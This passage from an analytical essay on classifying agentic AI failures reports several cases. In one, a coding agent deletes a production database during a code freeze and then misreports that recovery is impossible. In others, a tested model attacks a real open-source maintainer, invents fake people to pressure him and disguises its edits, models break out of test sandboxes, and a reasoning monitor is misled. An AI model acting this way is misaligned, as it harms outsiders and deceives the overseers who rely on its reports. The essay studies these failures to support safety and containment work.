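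An attacker could also exploit a vague approval message. The same interface flaw would then count as human-in-the-loop bypass and move from the safety column to the security column, even though the software hadn't changed. The 2025 whitepaper treats uninformed consent and deliberate bypasses together in its advice on interface design. So Microsoft's division helps identify the remedy for corrupted memory, but is much less helpful for approvals.

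### How the division measures up as a classification

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, drew on experience with attacks reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that responds to internet security incidents. They wanted the categories of a taxonomy to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They also warned that any taxonomy is an approximation of reality and will fall short on some of these criteria, so failing one of them isn't enough reason to reject a taxonomy.

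Logic textbooks also give an older rule, that a division should rest on one principle. Microsoft's rests on two, the loss of a security property and the effect on responsible AI. A failure can meet both criteria, so the categories aren't mutually exclusive. A library that shelved every book under either "French" or "history" would have the same problem with a French book about Napoleon.

Entries also overlap within a column. Howard and Longstaff criticised lists of attack terms for this reason, since a virus may contain a logic bomb (code that does its damage when some condition is met) and real attackers combine methods. The main result of a multi-agent jailbreak is agent compromise, which is a separate entry. In Microsoft's tests, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning frequently occurred together. These overlaps make it harder to count incidents by type, but they don't affect whether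 an incident is a safety or a security failure.

The two columns do better on coverage, because "responsible implementation of AI" is broad enough that almost anything an agent does wrong will fit under safety if it doesn't fit under security. The drawback is that the phrase could also cover most of the attacks, since an agent that leaks its users' email isn't a responsible implementation of AI.

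Whether different people would sort the same failures in the same way is an empirical question, and Bryan and colleagues report no test of it. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters for a division into two columns because two people who each labelled 16 of the 27 entries as security failures at random would still agree on about 52% of the list, on average.

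The same formula can compare each test with Microsoft's table, as if the test were a second coder:

| Test | Entries that match Microsoft's label | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 25 of 27 | 0.85 |
| Property | 23 of 27 | 0.68 |
| Harm | 16 of 27 | 0.27 |

The property test's kappa ranges from 0.60 to 0.76, depending on how one settles the two doubtful entries. These figures measure how well a rule reproduces one finished table, not how well two engineers would agree about a new failure.

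Studies of other taxonomies give some idea of how consistently people would classify the failure modes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers. For each failure, it recorded, among other things, whether the responsibility lay with the agent, something outside it, or both. In a pilot, kappa, which measures agreement between raters beyond chance, was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases.

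They then wrote more precise rules. One was to classify a failure by the stage at which the defect entered, if the evidence showed it, rather than by the final symptom. A second person later coded 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement (kappa) on who or what was responsible was 0.71 for the GitHub failures and 0.79 for those from papers. Agreement on the specific type of failure was 0.65 and 0.72, respectively.

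Li and colleagues give an example that bears on Microsoft's choice to define failures by their consequences. When a call to an outside tool fails, the agent may have invented a wrong argument, the tool may have been offline, or the tool may have returned garbled data that the agent didn't check. The symptom is similar each time, but each cause needs a repair in a different place. A developer wouldn't know where to look from a label based on the consequence.

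Training alone doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people with software engineering backgrounds practised on shared examples, then classified 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems using four categories. Their agreement on the main category, measured with a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.62. A fourth person then reviewed every run, and in 113 runs the final set of categories differed from the three coders' combined labels.

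*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a higher kappa of 0.85, from three experts who labelled 50 runs of AI agents doing research tasks. They needed five rounds to reach it, and they added, merged or clarified categories along the way. Because the experts had refined the categories together, a newcomer with only the written definitions would probably agree with them less.

Microsoft's whitepaper gives a short definition of each label but no rule for a failure that fits both. Microsoft could fix this by giving one test priority. If the label depended on the presence of an attacker, only excessive agency and loss of data provenance would have to change labels. If it depended on the loss of a security property, the vague approval request and the misread instruction would move to security. The entry on prioritization would have to be split, because its other scenario, about the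 laboratory agent, involves no loss of data. The attacker rule would require fewer changes to the table, but it would also require a new definition of security.

The choice between the attacker test and the property test affects how resource exhaustion is classified. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a safety failure and refers to "runaway API or compute use", which needs no attacker. Microsoft lists it as a security failure and describes an attacker who makes the agent waste resources. Both labels are correct under the attacker test, but under the property test both cases are security failures because the service becomes unavailable in each.

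### The taxonomy as a prompt for designers

Much of this criticism matters more because people use the labels to make decisions. Microsoft calls its updated taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Developers are supposed to ask whether each failure can happen in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. When Microsoft announced the first edition, it also recommended using the list to design agents and to probe them before launch.

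This is a good defence of the list. A developer who wonders whether an agent might misread "get rid of it" can add a confirmation step or keep a backup, whichever column the entry is in. Usefulness is one of Howard and Longstaff's criteria, and a list can be useful even if its categories overlap. But the defence holds only if the developer reads both columns. A security team that took only the 16 security entries would miss the vague approval request, even though its remedy is much the same as that for human-in-the-loop bypass.

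It also assumes that the entries lead developers to ask the right questions, but some are too narrow to do so. In Microsoft's scenario for resource exhaustion, an attacker's prompt makes a system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times. A developer who follows the entry will ask whether an attacker could cause this, but may not ask whether the agent could do it unaided. Li and colleagues describe such a failure, in which an agent keeps retrying a tool call and ignores the error message. A filter for malicious prompts would not prevent that, but a limit on the number of calls would stop both the accident and the attack.

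## Attackers, accidents and agents that misbehave on their own

In July 2025, an accident and an attack threatened the same kind of damage. A coding agent made by the US company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although nobody had tampered with the agent, and the data was lost at least for a while. An outsider planted an instruction in Amazon Q, a widely used coding assistant, to delete files and cloud resources, but the attack apparently destroyed nothing.

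### Two deletions

Replit's customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was building an application by describing to the agent what he wanted. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that emptied the production database. According to the account he posted on X, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely told him he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered by rolling the database back.

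The outsider in the Amazon case got in through the public repository where Amazon keeps the code of its extension for a popular code editor. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed an access token with overly broad permissions. Amazon then shipped the outsider's code to users in an official release. The code was supposed to start the assistant with its confirmation requests switched off and tell it to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. According to the bulletin, a syntax error stopped the code from running, and no customer's systems changed. The outsider told journalists that they had made the error deliberately and aimed to expose Amazon's poor security. If so, even this attacker intended to break in but not to delete anything.

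The attacker test puts Replit's failure under safety and Amazon's under security. The property test puts both under security, because Lemkin's database became unavailable and Amazon's extension lost its integrity, though this assumes that the database counts as part of the system. The harm test puts Replit's failure under safety and hardly applies to Amazon's, since nobody outside the company was harmed.

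The attacker test also predicts quite well what each company had to do to prevent a repeat. After a stranger got into its repository, Amazon needed a narrower token and a better check on code before release. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to Lemkin's case by announcing that the company would separate its development and production databases and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Neither company's changes would have prevented the other's incident.

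The test is less useful for limiting the damage, because the same measures would work in both cases. An agent without permission to delete production data can't delete it by mistake or on a stranger's orders. A confirmation step would also help, as long as the agent's own software can't skip it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the code planted in Amazon Q was written to turn confirmations off. Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups.

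### An agent that attacked strangers

It's clear in both deletions whether there was an attacker, but it's less clear when an agent that nobody has hijacked does what an attacker would do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented such a case in July 2026. It had given several models a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking challenge in which an agent must find a piece of protected data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

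According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

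AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its intended scope, although the agent also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agent to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that a model trained to behave well needed those instructions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules but hadn't broken any. That may be true of the rules in the prompt, but GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service.

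During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. If it had mistaken real people for simulated ones, its conduct would look more like an accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

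With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it prepared or carried out an attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The team also asked models directly whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of bad argument from their answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motivation is to complete the task.

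They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, some of them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
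| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates for newer Claude models may partly reflect their ability to recognise when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and its successors considered it much more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that its simulated tool results were fabricated.

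### How Anthropic described its models' conduct

Anthropic's description of such conduct changed as it investigated. When AISI disclosed the test in August, Anthropic said the incident showed a need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined the model itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic now called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

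Anthropic had already revised its account of separate incidents in a similar way. In tests built by an outside partner, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew of closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. Six weeks later, after studying these incidents more closely and finding a fourth, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to misalignment, meaning that the models hadn't acted as their developer intended. It admitted relying too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

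The models' apparent reasons also varied. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name resembled the fictional target's. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but continued in most replays. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and in replays only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet made it stop.

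A test based on the agent's intent might therefore classify Opus 4.7's conduct as an accident and Mythos 5's as closer to an attack. The companies whose systems the agents entered would have little use for that distinction, because in both cases they needed to know what the agents had taken or changed and whether the agents still had access.

Intent was hard to establish even under unusually good conditions. Anthropic had complete records of the runs, could replay them with altered evidence and could examine the models' internal activity. It still found only weak indications that Mythos 5's statements might differ from its internal state. A company that uses an agent through a vendor would normally have less evidence.

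Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also from October, covers Claude's behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. The company reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents in both alignment and security terms.

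Its phrase "unintended model actions" covers actions that the property test would put in different categories. Running commands on someone else's server breaches that server's integrity, and getting around an access restriction breaches confidentiality. Submitting the form may have breached neither, if the website accepted forms from anyone. In all these cases, "unintended" means that Anthropic and its staff did not want the action, though the model may still have acted on purpose.

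### Whether a misbehaving agent is an adversary

People who use the attacker test could try to bring such conduct under security with the following argument:

1. Security is about protecting systems from intentional adversaries.
2. An agent such as Mythos 5 in AISI's test acts purposefully against the wishes of its principals, the people on whose behalf it works.
3. Therefore, its conduct is a security failure.

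The first premise is the intent-based definition that Mühlberg and Lin and colleagues use. Anyone who prefers the property test will reject this premise, but they won't need the argument.

The second premise is that the agent acted purposefully and against its principals' wishes. Its conduct was purposeful at least in the sense that it took many steps towards one result and changed its approach when a step failed. Whether it went against its principals' wishes is less clear. AISI wanted the agent to attack only the simulated network, but hadn't told it not to attack strangers. The agent was also pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. The conduct therefore doesn't fit the narrower idea of agentic misalignment on Anthropic's research blog, in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for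 example to protect another model.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only with a third premise, that anyone who purposefully acts against their principals' wishes is an adversary. This isn't true of people. A builder who skips a safety check to finish on time acts on purpose and against his employer's wishes, but most people would call him reckless rather than an attacker. Anthropic likewise uses "recklessness" for its models' readiness to continue a task that could cause harm.

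Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, similarly separates prompt injection, where somebody tricks the AI system, from "genie behavior", where the system tries to comply with a request but does so in a way the user didn't want. With Raghavan, he compares genie behavior to the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, including his food and his daughter. On this view, the harm comes from the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. This is a good objection to calling the agent malicious, but a weaker one to calling the incident a security failure, since Schneier uses both descriptions for another incident. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the network of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to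 their test, and it calls this both genie behavior and "a major security failure".

Another objection is that training causes the misbehaviour. GeekWire traces such conduct to reward hacking, which Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy listed among unintentional failures. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, regardless of the evidence. If so, the agent resembles a badly designed product more than a criminal, and its developer has to fix it by changing the training.

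The evidence for this cause is still indirect. The AISI team lacked detailed information about how the companies train their models. Anthropic had that information for its own models and found biased reasoning in some training runs, but no single root cause. The behaviour also didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic did find that adding training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a later test, which supports training as a remedy whatever the original cause was.

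Besides, a cause in training doesn't settle how a defender should classify the conduct. Accidents and attacks need different treatment largely because an attacker searches for a weak point. An agent can also search, without any malice. Suppose a barrier stops 90% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. A single accidental attempt gets through 10% of the time, but an agent that makes 20 attempts gets through at least once with probability

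> 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns from its failures might do better than this. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for many attempts. When Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, it found a way to register without one. The reasons in AISI's table also matter, since a model that stops mainly because of obstacles may go further once somebody removes them. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

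In another respect, these agents are more like a source of accidents, because repeated tests can measure how often they misbehave, which isn't possible with a human criminal. AISI ran each of eight models through 100 scenarios to do this. Such rates could help an operator decide whether a model is fit for a task, but they become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

The strongest reason to treat the conduct as a security problem is that the agent searches for ways around barriers, which it can do without being an adversary. This would also distinguish Mythos 5 from Replit's agent, which, as far as Lemkin's account shows, ignored an instruction but didn't bypass any technical barrier.

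The answer also depends on whose system is being considered. For the maintainer of the open-source project, fake people were pushing malicious code, so he had good reason to treat it as an attack. AISI was testing the agent, which behaved in a way AISI hadn't intended. If each side applies the attacker test to its own system, the same incident can be a security failure for the project and a safety failure for AISI.

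### Containing an agent without settling its intent

Defenders can reply that they don't need to know what an agent intends. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI incident in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* as more about containment than attackers, and considers the established fundamentals of cybersecurity still decisive. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

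This works well for controls that act on what an agent does. A network rule that blocks connections to outside websites would have stopped the attack on the open-source project, regardless of what Mythos 5 concluded about the maintainer. It works less well for controls that rely on the agent's own explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's attack in the company's own incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

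The model's conduct remains relevant despite this reply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to "a failure of operational security" and to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents, but the model would have had the same tendencies in the next environment with a security gap. Anthropic therefore holds that Claude should behave appropriately even when other protections fail.

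Microsoft has moved towards treating agents themselves as something to contain. In November 2025, its *Beware of double agents*, whose title suggests betrayal, warned of new cybersecurity threats as organisations deploy agents. In October 2026, the company's security blog published Nadim Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders*. Microsoft's summary promotes two of its products as ways to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously, so the company has a commercial interest in comparing agents to insiders.

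"Insider" is a useful word here because it doesn't imply malice. In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, and the US government's cybersecurity agency counts both intentional and unintentional harm as insider threats. An employee may steal files, send them to the wrong address or lose a password to a thief. Replit's agent resembles the careless employee. If the planted code had worked, Amazon Q would have resembled an employee acting on a stranger's orders. The usual precautions, such as giving each person only the access they need and keeping a record of what they do, apply in all these cases.

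The 2025 edition has no such category. It treats agent misalignment as an effect that can have benign or adversarial causes, so an analyst has to find the failure mode behind it and use that label. This is straightforward if an attacker has poisoned the agent's memory. In AISI's test, nobody had planted anything, and the closest of the 27 entries is prioritization, which Microsoft lists under safety. An organisation that treats agents as insiders would have its security staff watch for the same conduct without first deciding what caused it.

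The comparison with employees has limits. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters some people, but we have no good reason to expect it to deter a model. Dismissing a dishonest employee removes the problem, whereas every copy of a model is likely to share its tendencies. Insider programmes also mainly protect the organisation that runs them. In July 2026, AISI's own systems were largely unharmed because no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack them, and the people at risk were outsiders who didn't know about the test.

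## Loss of user trust as an effect of failures

Microsoft's 2025 edition treats loss of user trust, like agent misalignment, as an effect of failures, and so classifies it as neither a safety failure nor a security failure. The distinction between effects and failure modes comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Bryan and colleagues say they used.

### Causes, modes and effects

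In FMEA, engineers list what each part of a system should do and the ways it could fail to do it, which are called failure modes. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), which outlines a generic procedure, gives the example of a bearing that cracks. The engineers then look for the causes of each failure mode and trace its effects, first on nearby parts and then on the whole system. Poor lubrication might crack the bearing, for instance, and the machine might then stop.

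Next, the engineers give three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how likely the failure is, and detection how hard it is to notice, so a high detection score is bad news. The product is called the risk priority number:

> risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose an email assistant sometimes sends a file to the wrong person. The cause is that two contacts have similar names, the failure mode is choosing the wrong one, and the effect is a leak. A team might score this 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, for a product of 168. If the assistant then has to show the full address before it sends anything, the detection score might drop to 2 and the product to 48. The scores help a team decide what to fix first, but they are rough judgements, so they don't show that the risk has fallen by exactly 71%.

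The user may also stop trusting the assistant, and the team might give that effect a severity of 5. If the team uses only the worst effect in its calculation, as teams often do, the loss of trust doesn't change the result. It would matter more for an assistant that keeps getting small facts wrong, because the loss of trust may then be the worst effect.

Bryan and colleagues publish no such scores. FMEA doesn't strictly require them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the plain method from an extended version that ranks failure modes, usually by severity and probability. For the existing failure modes, Bryan and colleagues explain in words why agents increase the risk. They argue, for example, that resource exhaustion becomes more likely and harder to detect when fewer people oversee the work. Without scores, a reader can't tell how much user trust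 Microsoft expects to lose from a given failure, or whether that loss matters more than a leak.

### The eight effects

The whitepaper defines eight effects. The last two columns of the table count how many of the novel entries name each one.

| Effect | Meaning | Novel security entries (of 6) | Novel safety entries (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misalignment | The agent pursues a purpose its user or creator doesn't want | 6 | 0 |
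| Agent action abuse | An attacker uses the agent's abilities for a malicious task | 6 | 0 |
| Agent denial of service | The agent can no longer do its job, or barely can | 6 | 0 |
| Incorrect decision-making | A user or the system decides wrongly because of flawed information or reasoning | 6 | 2 |
| User trust erosion | A user trusts a system, process, function or organisation less, which affects later use | 6 | 3 |
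| Impact outside intended environment | The agent affects something beyond its intended limits | 0 | 0 |
| User harm | The user suffers physical, psychosocial or other harm | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge loss | A person, organisation or society loses knowledge or abilities | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the ten novel entries list user trust erosion as an effect; the exception is organizational knowledge loss. Both safety and security failures can therefore erode user trust.

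The counts are weaker evidence than they look. All six security entries list the same six effects, so Microsoft may not have analysed each entry separately. The nine entries that list trust erosion are the same nine that list user harm, so the lists don't help predict when a failure would erode trust without harming the user.

Bryan and colleagues say they list potential effects for every failure mode, but the 17 entries on existing failure modes list none. The taxonomy therefore never connects hallucination, an obvious reason to distrust an AI system, with loss of trust. The entries on hallucination and misinterpretation mention trust only as something that increases the damage, especially when an agent can make decisions without human involvement. Microsoft's announcement of the 2026 update discusses trust only between parts of a system, such as when one agent accepts another's false claim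 about its permissions.

### Where the levels mix

The taxonomy doesn't always separate failure modes from effects. It lists knowledge loss as an effect and organizational knowledge loss as a failure mode, and the first effect it gives for that failure mode is knowledge loss. Other entries look more like causes. An agent with incorrect permissions has the access it would need to do something wrong, but it hasn't done so yet.

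In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ganesh Pai (2019) noted a similar problem in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy. He observed that many entries described failures of machine learning components, while others described failures in the process of developing them. He thought the process failures would be potential causes of the component failures, and he asked whether it was common to combine the two. He gave no examples, but incomplete testing fits his description of a process failure. A team might skip a test while developing a self-driving car, and the car might later misread a road sign as a result.

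One defence is that engineers can apply FMEA at several levels, and an effect at one level may be a failure mode at the next. If a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent and its staff lose the skill, that loss is an effect of using the agent. At the level of the whole company, being unable to produce its accounts is itself a failure.

By the same reasoning, lost trust could be a failure mode. If nurses ignore a reliable alarm because an earlier one was faulty, the ward's system for protecting patients has failed even though the alarm works. That would probably count as a safety failure, unless someone had deliberately discredited the alarm. Microsoft's whitepaper lists knowledge loss as both a failure mode and an effect but lists loss of trust only as an effect, and it doesn't explain why.

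*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version of FMEA for AI that lists failure modes, causes, observable signals and controls separately. A team using separate lists can at least see when it has put a cause in the wrong one.

### When losing trust is reasonable

People should lose trust in a system that is less reliable than they thought, although the word "erosion" suggests damage. Someone who stops using an assistant that leaks her email has learned something useful. The loss of trust is harmful when people abandon a reliable system. If people trusted the system too much, a failure that makes them more careful may even do some good.

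For example, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 80 of them right, and its user approves them all. After a failure, she approves only 70 of a similar 100. If the 30 she rejects include all 20 wrong ones, she blocks every error but also ten good actions. If all 30 are right, she blocks 30 good actions and still approves every error. Counting only approvals would show the same loss of trust in both cases.

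Some evidence suggests that people trust agents too much. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how well users notice attacks on agents, 97.0% of users trusted agents to perform tasks correctly, but only 8.6% perceived any risk in the basic test. Those who perceived the attacks had started with less trust. That doesn't prove that distrust made them alert, since people who know more about security may be both warier and better at spotting attacks. Still, a security team might not want to restore all the trust lost after a failure, particularly because attackers can exploit users' trust, which the software security non-profit OWASP lists as a separate risk.

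One system's failure may also reduce trust in reliable systems, because people may blame all AI systems for what one of them did. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two experiments in which about 700 people each read about an AI or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, readers of this version thought worse of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, depending on which they had read about. In the second, the assistant had a name, and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but the human's didn't affect their opinion of humans.

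These experiments measured moral judgements about a fictional assistant, so they don't show that anyone would stop using a reliable product. But Manoli and colleagues cite 13 earlier experiments, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. In those, an AI's failure affected people's view of other AIs more than a human's failure affected their view of other humans. A company could therefore lose its users' trust because someone else's AI failed, and its FMEA would not include that cause.

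### How trust changes after a failure

Loss of trust seems to depend heavily on whether people find out about the failure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's initial answer.

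The assistant changed the student's mind 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. So four errors in a row reduced trust considerably, but most students still followed the assistant. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students the correct answers, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Across the whole project, they report that a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time with feedback and 48% without. The 21% is much lower than the 61% in the first experiment, probably because the last question in that experiment was one the student had felt unsure about.

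The students also rated how likely it was that the assistant had made honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. For the assistant that was always wrong, the averages were almost the same, 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The attacker test depends on the difference between error and deception, so if users can't tell them apart, their loss of trust is poor evidence of whether a failure belongs under safety or security.

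Trust can also recover quickly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with an automated car and asked them eight times during each drive how much they trusted it. On one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell at once but fully recovered during the drive, whether the swerves came early or late. Microsoft's definition of trust erosion includes an effect on later use of the system, so this brief drop might not qualify. It's also doubtful that the drivers should have fully trusted the car again so soon, since nobody had repaired it.

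*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), an older simulator experiment, compared an attack with a fault. It recruited 38 people, 37 of whom finished, and gave them a word puzzle to do while the car drove itself. In one condition, the screens failed to show the turn signals. In the other, a touchscreen message demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect the driver's personal data. Trust scores on questionnaires didn't differ significantly between the conditions, but behaviour did. After the missing signals, 32 people went back to their puzzle, compared with 24 after the ransom demand.

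This doesn't show that people react more strongly to malice, because the ransom demand was also much more noticeable than the missing signals. But the experiment does illustrate how distrust can cause harm. The attack didn't affect the car's driving, but one person took control after seeing the message and crashed about four seconds after it appeared. The driver couldn't have known that only the screen was affected, so taking over was understandable.

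Reactions also vary widely. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group apparently first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to each rate five kinds of failure from a list of 23. People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate work again than people who only thought it plausible, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Experience may teach people to cope, but the researchers recruited only people who use agents often, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part.

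### If nobody measures trust

The experiments suggest that a team can't infer lost trust from the failure itself, so it has to measure trust separately. If loss of trust is classed as neither a safety effect nor a security effect, both teams could easily leave it out. The security team may close a case once the data is safe and the service is running, while the team responsible for fairness and transparency may regard a breach as a security matter. Neither team would then know whether users had come back.

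Ranking failures can also hide a gradual loss of trust. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted FMEA to monitor an agent system for auditors while it runs. In a test with synthetic documents, their rules referred 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking. A marginal finding means the result is worse than it should be but still usable. This approach is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but users might lose patience with thousands of slightly poor results, even if no single result was bad enough for a person to investigate.

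User complaints won't reveal all of these failures. Only about half of the participants in the study by Mittal and colleagues could describe a specific failure unprompted. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 were familiar with it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it beforehand. Participants also expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. The email assistant in Microsoft's experiment forwarded messages quietly, so its user would have had no reason to trust it less while the leak continued.

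Measuring trust alone could do harm, because telling people the truth may lower their trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, participants rated an AI's advice before and after a debriefing. In the control group of 250 people, the average rating of their intention to rely on the advice fell from about 4.2 to 3.6. A company that rewarded a team for high trust scores would therefore give the team a reason not to disclose a breach.

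A better measure would compare how often users accept an agent's work when it is right with how often they accept it when it is wrong. The team would need to check a sample of the work independently, which takes time. The team should also ask users what they no longer trust. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students, separates distrust of an agent's output from "delegation regret", which people feel when an agent does more than they authorised, even if the result is good. Better output would help with distrust, but for delegation regret, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do.

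## Bias and unequal treatment on both sides of the division

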